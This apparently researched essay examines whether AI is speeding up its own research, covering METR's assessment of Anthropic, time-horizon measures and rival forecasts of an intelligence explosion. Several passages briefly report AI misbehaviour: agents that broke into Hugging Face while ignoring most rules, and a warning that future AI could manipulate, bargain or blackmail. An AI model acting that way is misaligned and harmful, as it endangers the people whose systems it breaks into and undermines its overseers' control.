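Reed's TSMC example matters more for a loop that includes chip factories than for one that runs on software alone. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies have unmatched data on their own work, which gives them an advantage in AI research that they lack in almost every other field. Their code, experiment records and internal discussions cover many of the skills on Reed's list, and every project an agent carries out adds another record.

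This helps less with decisions whose results take a long time to appear. To find out whether a two-year research programme was a good idea, a company has to wait two years, and even a large company has only a few such programmes to learn from.

Patel offers some evidence about how much of the necessary data depends on outside experts. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data had improved pre-training more than better designs had. Ho and Whitfill thought an explosion would be less likely if most past progress had come from data. But Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that the datasets got better mainly because AI researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples. That work is AI research, so AI could learn to do it.

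The study covers only pre-training, while the shortage McIntyre describes concerns the reinforcement learning environments used afterwards. Both can be right, because a company may be able to filter the internet without outside help and still need security experts to build good practice tasks.

### Patel's change of mind

At the end of 2025, Patel was one of the best-known people arguing that AI's missing abilities would hold it back. In an essay reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he described himself as moderately pessimistic about the short term and extremely optimistic about the long term. AI companies were using reinforcement learning to build one skill after another into their models. He argued that this would be pointless if an AI that learned like a person were close, because such an AI could pick up the skills on the job. He saw the lack of continual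 learning as the main obstacle, and he did not take success on verifiable tasks as a sign that anyone was about to overcome it.

By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, says that earlier in the year he would have guessed that it was most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. What changed his mind was partly evidence that AI was already speeding up the work of AI companies, but above all its progress in mathematics:

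- In 2023, a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers.
- In 2024, models could solve hardly any problems from high-school competitions.
- In 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- In 2026, AI began solving open research problems, and OpenAI announced that a model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours.

Patel argues that AI research is like the parts of mathematics where AI has done best, because in both, persistence and knowledge of many fields help a lot and results are easy to measure. His example is the transformer, which people could have invented two years earlier, according to the AI researcher Sholto Douglas. Many researchers had already recognised the value of attention, its central mechanism. An AI that tried every promising combination of known ideas might have found the transformer sooner.

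Patel also thinks that AI's weaknesses matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of solved problems can disappoint them. AI companies mostly want models that train more cheaply or perform better, and they will use a method that works even if nobody understands why.

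Patel still says that models' poor ability to learn makes them less useful in most jobs, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. In 2025, he thought AI would need to learn more like a person before it could transform much of the economy, but he now expects it to automate AI research first, and the automated research to produce the missing abilities.

Cindy Wu objected to this on X. She argued that most of the difficulty of building general AI lies in turning vague goals into measurements that a system can improve without cheating, and that Patel takes a solution for granted. Patel answered with several measurements that he thinks would be hard to game, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added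 that good learning methods tend to be useful well beyond the task that inspired them. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, for example, but it turned out to work for images too.

These measurements are good ways to recognise progress, but some of them are little help in deciding what to try next. A researcher who learns that a model failed to discover general relativity still doesn't know what to change. To guide such changes, the loop needs frequent signals that reward partial progress, and of the three measurements, only prediction error clearly provides them.

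A more serious weakness in the comparison with mathematics is that failed attempts can be much more expensive in AI research. An AI can try a million approaches to a theorem and discard all but one for little more than the cost of running the model. If the proof-checking program accepts the final proof, the theorem is settled. In AI research, each attempt may require training a network on scarce chips, and an improvement in a small network may disappear in a large one. Persistence is therefore a much less effective substitute for judgement in AI research than in mathematics.

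The transformer is another example. It is easy in hindsight to see which ideas belonged together, but a researcher in 2015 faced a vast number of possible combinations and could test very few. Since the transformer's advantage is greatest with a lot of computing power, it might not have stood out in a small test. An automated researcher would have needed either good judgement about which combinations to try or enough chips to try a great many of them.

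Mathematicians also chose the problems that AI has solved. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859, and mathematicians generally agreed that it was important. Defector points out that new conjectures usually come from struggling to prove old ones, so AI could use up the supply faster than people replace it. AI research is less likely to run out of goals, because making training cheaper remains useful however often someone achieves it. But the field has no ready-made list of experiments that will achieve that goal, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were bad at choosing experiments.

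Patel's argument is therefore strongest for work that can be scored easily and reliably, such as making training code faster. AI will probably become superhuman at much of that work, as it has in mathematics. The argument doesn't establish how much of AI research can be scored this way, and by Amdahl's law that share limits how much research as a whole can speed up.

### An explosion in AI research or in everything

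Even a loop that overcame all these obstacles might produce an AI that is superhuman only at AI research and other fields where results are quick to check. Transformer describes an explosion in which AI first automates its own research, which is digital and largely verifiable, and then has to extend its abilities to the rest of the world. Someone can accept that the first stage could happen and still doubt the second.

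Davidson thinks the second would follow fairly easily. If an AI quickly learned to practise law, play unfamiliar games and predict which drugs will work, it would probably have a general method of learning rather than three separate skills. It might then need only a little human data to learn physical work. Patel makes a similar argument from past AI progress. GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at almost everything, even though companies concentrated on a limited number of skills. He expects that if automated research compressed that much progress into one year, the resulting AI would be general in the way people are.

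Sceptics reply that all of Davidson's examples could take place on a computer. Transformer notes that swinging a sword in a video game is very different from swinging a real one. AI could in principle create artificial data about the physical world to practise on, but today's models don't understand messy situations well enough to do this accurately. To make good artificial data, they would need the real data they are short of.

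Chan and colleagues also say that an agent working in biology, unlike one testing changes to training code, may have to wait for a slow, expensive experiment whose result is hard to interpret. Defector argues that physics, too, is somewhat protected from AI, because experiments have to decide between theories that all work on paper. It reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

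An AI could also become capable in a field without changing it quickly. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of patient trials. If a superhuman AI did everything else instantly, the drug would still take six years, so development would be only about 1.7 times as fast. Given enough patients and money, the AI could test many more drugs at once, but it would still need at least five years to learn any drug's five-year effects. Chan and colleagues add the need to build supply chains and comply with regulations, and conclude that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technological progress.

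Hacking has few of these delays. It takes place on computers, and an attacker usually finds out at once whether an attack worked. An explosion confined to verifiable fields could therefore produce an AI that can break into almost any computer system long before one that can cure a disease.

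## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

A weak version of the feedback loop, in which AI assists human researchers, could already be running. The evaluation organisation METR studied Anthropic from the inside and concluded in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Other figures go as high as 12 times, but many of them measure something other than the speed of model improvement.

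People often confuse four quantities: the share of code that AI writes, the productivity of one worker, the pace of a whole company's progress, and how quickly that pace is increasing. A high value for one doesn't guarantee a high value for the next, and only the last would show that an intelligence explosion was under way.

### From lines of code to productive workers

Anthropic's Claude models write more than 80% of the code the company merges into its software, according to company figures reported by Tom's Hardware, which notes that nobody has audited them. That share alone doesn't show that anyone works faster, because checking the models' code may take as long as writing code used to.

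In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers also contributed about eight times as much code per person per day as they did before 2025. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure is based on lines of code, regardless of quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and found that in every economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him. A simple model shows how such a calculation can work. Suppose that

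research output = code^a × other work^(1−a)

where a is the importance of coding. If other work stays the same and code rises eightfold, output rises by a factor of 8^a, which is 2 if a is one third and 2.8 if a is one half. But if the AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of 1.6 or 2.

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions, they estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate a few months earlier for the model Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the poll results as very weak evidence.

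A stricter test is whether a company would give up its AI to have its technical staff work four times as fast, including in meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes this as one way to understand Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Its author thinks Anthropic's AI is very unlikely to be that useful.

People can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took about 20% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

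METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR doesn't trust the results. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. If AI helped these developers most, the trial would underestimate its benefits. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. The first trial is therefore poor evidence about productivity in late 2026, but still a good reason to distrust polls.

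### From one worker to a whole company

Even an accurate figure for one worker wouldn't give the speed-up for the company, because faster researchers still have to wait for chips. If research effort is K^γ · L^(1−γ), with Ho and Whitfill's weight of one third for labour, making every researcher 12 times as productive on the same chips multiplies research effort by

12^(1/3) ≈ 2.3

In this version of the formula, a fourfold gain in productivity multiplies it by only 1.6. Nobody knows whether this version is right, so the calculation doesn't confirm what Anthropic's employees say. But their answers and METR's much lower estimate for the company could both be right.

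A company that is progressing faster than before is not necessarily still accelerating. Suppose its pace over a year averages 1.9 times the old one. The invented figures in this table show three ways that could happen:

| Pattern | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Rising | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Fading | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

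The models improve by the same amount over the year in all three cases, but only the second could be the beginning of an intelligence explosion. In the first, a company has adopted a better way of working and stayed at its new speed. In the third, a single advance has sped up progress, but the effect is fading. At a constant 1.9 times the earlier pace, two years of progress would take almost 13 months, well short of compressing years into months.

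### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure the third quantity. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

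METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the METR team was not unanimous and that it relied on records and interviews without trying the unreleased models.

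The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, affected the result. Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, had given an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) credits the newer models with the rise to 1.9. Without them, it would be easier to argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos Preview, in the spring of 2026, and otherwise carried on as before.

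### How firm the figure of 1.9 is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, it got results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The assumption matters so much partly because the best models get nearly full marks on many of the tests. In the formula behind the index, with a slope of 1, raising a score from 50% to 52% takes a capability increase of 0.08. Raising it from 96% to 98% takes 0.71, about nine times as much. A few badly written questions can therefore change a leading model's position considerably, a problem that harder tests would reduce.

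METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4, below the original 95% interval, when it included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was. That would be a reason to prefer 1.4. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison and be a reason to keep 1.9.

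### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its guess is that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. To find out how fast Anthropic would have progressed with the help of AI alone, take 80% of the increase over the old pace:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

This is about 1.7 times the old pace. If the causes multiply instead of adding up, the result is nearly the same (1.9^0.8 ≈ 1.67). The starting figure matters much more. With the all-developer estimate of 1.4, AI alone would give 1.3 times the old pace, and with 2.9, the highest alternative, it would give 2.5 times.

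Even 1.7 may be too high as an average for the whole year. The 80% is a guess about October 2026, but the 1.9 covers the whole period since October 2025, and METR thinks other causes played a large role early on. If AI accounted for only half of the increase on average, it alone would bring the pace to 1.45.

One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now try far more with AI. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

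A LessWrong user offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nobody attributed that to AI doing research, because agents were not good enough yet. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic just began to benefit from the same method later, and each company had a single speed-up.

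This explanation fits the public scores well. It also fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. It is harder to assess for 2026, because METR also saw internal evidence that it couldn't publish. If AI is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, whereas a new training method could raise it once and leave it at the higher level.

Anthropic may also have caught up by spending more. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites Garicano and Imas, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's because a company can increase its staff and its computing power for experiments without increasing training compute any faster than before. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview might have done unusually well because it was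 an especially large model. METR's evidence on training compute makes model size a less plausible explanation for the whole year, though size could still explain part of the jump in the spring.

### Anthropic's warning threshold

METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on automated research. According to the public version, AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than before, partly because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

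The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The number matters because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI research, which Naam describes as the point at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

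If only AI's contribution counts, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, an overall pace of 1.9 becomes about 1.7, just short of the threshold of 2. The overall pace would have to reach 2.25, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and that is well within METR's range. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the new assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.7 and 2 is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so a rule that depends on it can't give a clear answer.

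METR (2026) had already disagreed with Anthropic over such evidence in May, when it reviewed the company's February Risk Report. It agreed that an older model, Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of automating research and causing a catastrophe, but found the company's evidence inadequate. The staff survey was small and poorly worded, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up *before* AI could do all the research.

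By autumn METR had much better evidence, but the public can't check most of it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making its models more capable.

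Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis within weeks.

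The company's argument for secrecy is reasonable, since explaining how to speed up AI research would help its competitors, but it doesn't make the hidden evidence more convincing to outsiders. They have to trust METR's judgement, which METR itself says is not ideal for such an important question.

### How time horizons work

METR also measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. The measure was meant to give old and new models a common scale, which individual benchmarks don't provide because AI companies master one after another.

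Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR built the original version. It combined three sets of tasks, which ranged from steps in programming that take a person a second to research problems that take a full working day. It timed people on the tasks and then tested AI on them. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fitted a curve to the results. A simple version is

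chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b says how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and h is eight hours, the model succeeds on half of the eight-hour tasks but on 80% of the two-hour ones. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't be trusted with a working day's worth of any job. It also doesn't necessarily work for eight hours, because it may finish in minutes.

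METR first found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. In January 2026 it revised its test, adding longer tasks and removing some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth on the revised test at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies could no longer increase reinforcement learning so quickly once it took up a large share of computing power.

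The best models have since become too capable for METR's tasks to measure accurately. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so METR needs enough tasks that the model often fails to estimate it. If a model passes nearly every task, many different curves fit its results, and a horizon of 20 hours is hard to distinguish from one of 60. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

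Writing longer tasks is slow and expensive. Having one person do each of 100 forty-hour tasks at $150 an hour would cost $600,000, and METR would want several people per task. Long projects also tend to have vaguer goals, so they are harder to score automatically.

Some forecasters therefore estimate horizons from the capability index. In METR's sample, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five ECI points. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the most powerful models had an 80% horizon of 30 to 40 hours. But the last reliable measurement of that horizon was about four hours, for Mythos Preview. Todd's estimate assumes that the relationship holds for three doublings beyond the range anyone has measured.

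### Real research at OpenAI and Google

Naam thinks these estimates are badly wrong about real work. In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its AI succeeded at internal tasks of different lengths, and it updated them in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for one period. From these figures, Naam calculated that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google.

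Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous instructions, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Even so, the horizon predicted from the capability index was 33 times as long as the real-world horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. He says the gap at OpenAI also grew between June and October, because the company's real-world horizon increased much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

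Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, whereas an expert who knows a particular piece of software might finish the same task up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction, the largest Naam's account allows, would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold, so some of the gap probably reflects how much messier real work is.

The growth at OpenAI is harder to interpret. As models improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hold down the success rate. OpenAI also changed its method between the two publications. Naam's evidence about AI research is more direct than extrapolations from benchmarks, but the trend he describes covers only a few months.

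A short horizon at 80% success doesn't mean that AI is of little help. Suppose a task takes a researcher two hours, AI gets it right half the time, and checking the result takes ten minutes. If the researcher starts from scratch after every failure, the average time is

10 + 0.5 × 120 = 70 minutes

The researcher works 1.7 times as fast, although the AI is far from 80% reliable. If checking took an hour, the researcher would save no time. Naam's figures and METR's can therefore both be right. METR was told that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, and it found that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Naam's evidence is strong evidence that AI isn't close to doing the company's work unaided, but much weaker evidence against a doubling of the pace.

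### Do tests of verifiable tasks overstate progress?

METR limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks, and the index it relied on consists largely of tasks that a program or another model can grade. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani describe METR's concern that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks.

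Anthropic's own figures give some reason to expect wider progress. Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. In a recurring test of making training code run faster, Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The first result is more informative, because speeding up code is the kind of verifiable work at which AI should excel. But both tests involve code, and Anthropic did the scoring.

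The tests almost certainly overstate how much research AI can do alone. The short tasks at OpenAI and Google are evidence of this. So are the papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents produced, in which the engineering was good but the decisions about what to try next were bad. It is less clear that the tests overstate the *rate* of improvement. If AI's horizon on real research were 33 times shorter than on benchmarks but also grew tenfold a year, it would be only about a year and a half behind the benchmark horizon. If it doubled half as often, the gap would keep widening. Naam's data favour slower growth, but they cover too short a period to show how much slower.

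### Is the pace still rising?

METR saw some signs that AI is already speeding up its own development. Its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen further in recent months. Staff also described early signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. METR found no serious shortage of algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress within a year. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

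METR's estimates have also risen since September, though not necessarily because the pace increased. METR (2026) had ten working days to test Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the estimate at that time was a speed-up factor of at least 1.5. Six weeks later METR's figure was about 2, but by then it had seen far more internal data. Those data came from one company, and the three newest models finished training within about four months of one another, too short a time to distinguish a rising pace from a steady one.

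## What does the difference imply for forecasts of a sudden explosion?

Most people who forecast an intelligence explosion agree with the critics that today's AI is unlike a human mind. But some people think this difference rules out an explosion, and others think it hardly matters. Still others think it delays an explosion and makes it more abrupt, or that it makes AI superhuman in some fields long before others. In late 2026, the dates forecasters derived from these views ranged from early 2027 to the middle of the century.

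### LeCun and Marcus: the wrong kind of AI

Yann LeCun thinks that a system trained mainly on text gets too shallow a grasp of the world to plan well in it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks do well on cases close to their training data but become unreliable further away, and that the remedy is to combine them with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI programs. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described a path to superintelligence within a few years. According to tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*, Marcus compared it to a Netflix thriller and dismissed it as science-fiction nonsense.

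Both men object to a method of building AI, and neither says that machines can never match people. Their objection rules out an explosion only if today's systems also can't help find a better method, which is a much stronger claim. An agent doesn't need to know how a cup falls to run experiments on a network that might learn it, so language models could speed up LeCun's own line of research.

Marcus has said what would prove him wrong about current AI. In late 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that by the end of 2027 AI would not be able to do eight of ten tasks. These include following the plot of a new film, writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a program can check. Although the bet is a good test of breadth, it is a poor test of the feedback loop, since AI could fail at films and novels and still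 be excellent at AI research. If AI wrote open-ended research papers that experts accepted, that would be more direct evidence against him, because the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed to do this. METR's finding that AI probably caused most of Anthropic's speed-up is already evidence against the view that AI of this kind can't contribute to its own development.

### Pachocki and the AI Futures Project: alien, but good at research

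OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts the critics' premise but still expects recursive self-improvement. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, he argues that a model's intelligence comes from large-scale computation rather than a design people can easily interpret, and that its reasoning can differ significantly from human cognition, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns Of AI Risks, Calls For Slower Development* reports. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智，全人类都要刹车了* adds that he calls machine intelligence alien because it came from a process quite unlike human evolution, so nobody should assume that it has human morals or extends a principle to new situations as a person would. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face followed a rule against tricking people while ignoring practically every other rule.

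According to the same account, Pachocki strongly expects, based on internal results, that progress can continue at its present rate until AI improves itself recursively. Mowshowitz (2026) puts the timeline at "a few years" in *An Alien Mind*, a commentary that borrows the essay's title. So Pachocki thinks the difference greatly affects whether people can control AI but hardly affects whether AI can do research. Outsiders can't check the internal results, but he does not write like someone promoting a product. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* quotes him as saying that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

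Dario Amodei of Anthropic held a similar view in February 2026. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports that he found the difference between how models and people learn an interesting puzzle, but thought it probably didn't matter. In his view, learning from the prompt falls somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning. He gave a 90% chance that what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre would exist within ten years. He said that even if AI never generalised beyond verifiable tasks, it would still be able to do all of those.

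Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, builds this attitude into its definitions. Its main milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The definition doesn't depend on how the AI learns or whether it can do anything else. Kokotajlo told Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that limitations such as data inefficiency will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has automated research and progress accelerates. On this view, the loop can start without human-like learning and produce it later. Patel has come to expect superintelligence by 2030 for much the same reason.

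Events in 2027 should provide evidence about this. If AI takes over more and more of the engineering while progress stays at about twice its old pace, research must depend on something AI still lacks.

### Byrnes: later, and with less warning

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now does AI safety research at the Astera Institute, agrees with LeCun that language models won't become superintelligent, but does not find this reassuring. He set out why in *Foom & Doom*, a pair of essays from June 2025. ("Foom" is slang for AI going from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly.) The argument runs roughly as follows:

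1. The human cortex seems to use a fairly simple, general method of learning. With much the same brains as Stone Age hunters, people learned to write software and fly to the Moon, which evolution had not prepared them for.
2. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating what people have written. They don't use the cortex's method, which nobody has yet worked out.
3. When somebody does, the first version that looks impressive will already be close to superintelligence. Byrnes guessed that the remaining work might take 30 person-years or less.
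4. Such an AI would need little computing power by today's standards, and the world will by then be full of data centres built for language models.

About six months later, Shapira interviewed Byrnes in *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*. Byrnes still saw brain-like AI as the next generation and expected it to be much less friendly than today's models.

Because of the fourth step, a delay would make the explosion more abrupt. If one brain-like AI fits on one chip, a company with a million chips can run a million copies as soon as the first one works. If the company's stock of chips triples every year, a five-year delay makes that initial population 3⁵ = 243 times as large. Outsiders might notice very little beforehand, because a team of 30 could do 30 person-years of work in one year.

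LeCun and Byrnes therefore start from the same claim about language models but reach very different forecasts. They disagree about the third step, which is how far the first working version would be from a superhuman one.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI with human feedback, had answered this kind of argument in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that someone will build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is extremely good at it. The mediocre one will be worth money, so companies will use it, and the world will already be changing fast when the better one arrives. He defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be a break with history. Output has to grow 19% a year to double in four years, while at 3% a year it takes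 about 23 years.

Humans pulled far ahead of other apes after fairly small changes to the brain, which suggests that a small change to AI might have a similarly large effect. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting apes for their ability to invent technology, so a large improvement in that ability could remain within easy reach for a long time before it evolved. AI companies are always looking for useful abilities, so they are less likely to overlook one.

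So far, AI's development looks more like Christiano's account. Agents were useful before they worked well, and work on continual learning in 2026 produced several partial methods and no sudden solution. Byrnes can reply that these are fixes for language models, while his forecast is about a different method. His forecast is hard to test in advance because, if it is right, there will be few visible signs until late. It would be much less convincing if someone built a recognisably brain-like system and then needed years of ordinary engineering to make it work well.

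### Can a better algorithm use the chips that already exist?

Byrnes's argument assumes that a new method could achieve a lot on existing hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. It starts from an earlier estimate, based on hundreds of language models, that better algorithms made training more than 10,000 times as efficient over ten years, while the computing power used in training grew about ten-million-fold. The study found that only a minor share of the efficiency gain came from improvements that help equally at every scale. Most of it depended on increasing scale, so developers needed ever more computing power to benefit.

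Suppose a new method halves the cost of a small training run, and the factor by which it reduces the cost doubles each time the run becomes ten times larger. In a run a million times larger, it would cut the cost by a factor of 2 × 2⁶ = 128. A large company would therefore gain far more from the method than a small laboratory would.

Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case, in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. A simple formula that behaves this way is

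capability = T × min(A, T)

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 1,000 and A is 10, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 makes it 1,000,000, a hundredfold leap without a single new chip. Raising A further then achieves nothing until the company has more compute.

This makes it less likely that a handful of people with modest hardware will discover the new method, as in one version of Byrnes's scenario. They might test it and see nothing remarkable. A leap is still possible at a company with an enormous stock of chips. Under the formula, how large that leap could be depends on how far algorithms lag behind hardware. The study also covers only language models. A brain learns from little data on about 20 watts, so an AI that worked like one might not follow the same pattern.

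The same limit applies to automated researchers that improve language models. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model to account for the training needed before a software improvement takes effect, which reduced the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

### Smith, Narayanan and Kapoor: superhuman here, ordinary there

The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, thinks people make too much of whether there will be an explosion. He points out that nobody calls AI's rapid rise in mathematics an intelligence explosion. If AI keeps improving at its present steady rate, he expects it to become superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years, with or without a feedback loop.

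Smith expects the economy to grow in bursts rather than smoothly along with it. A technology usually has little effect on an industry until it becomes useful enough to be worth adopting. Productivity in that industry then rises very quickly for a short time. He cites research on electrification and on computer-controlled machines, and calls such bursts "little local Singularities". Since industries reach that point at different times, there would be many bursts spread over time rather than one on a single date.

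In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a slower version of this process. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last is the slowest, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Electric motors took decades to transform manufacturing because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and workflows around them. This is compatible with Smith's bursts, since each factory could change quickly once its owner decided to rebuild. The whole economy took decades because owners decided at different times.

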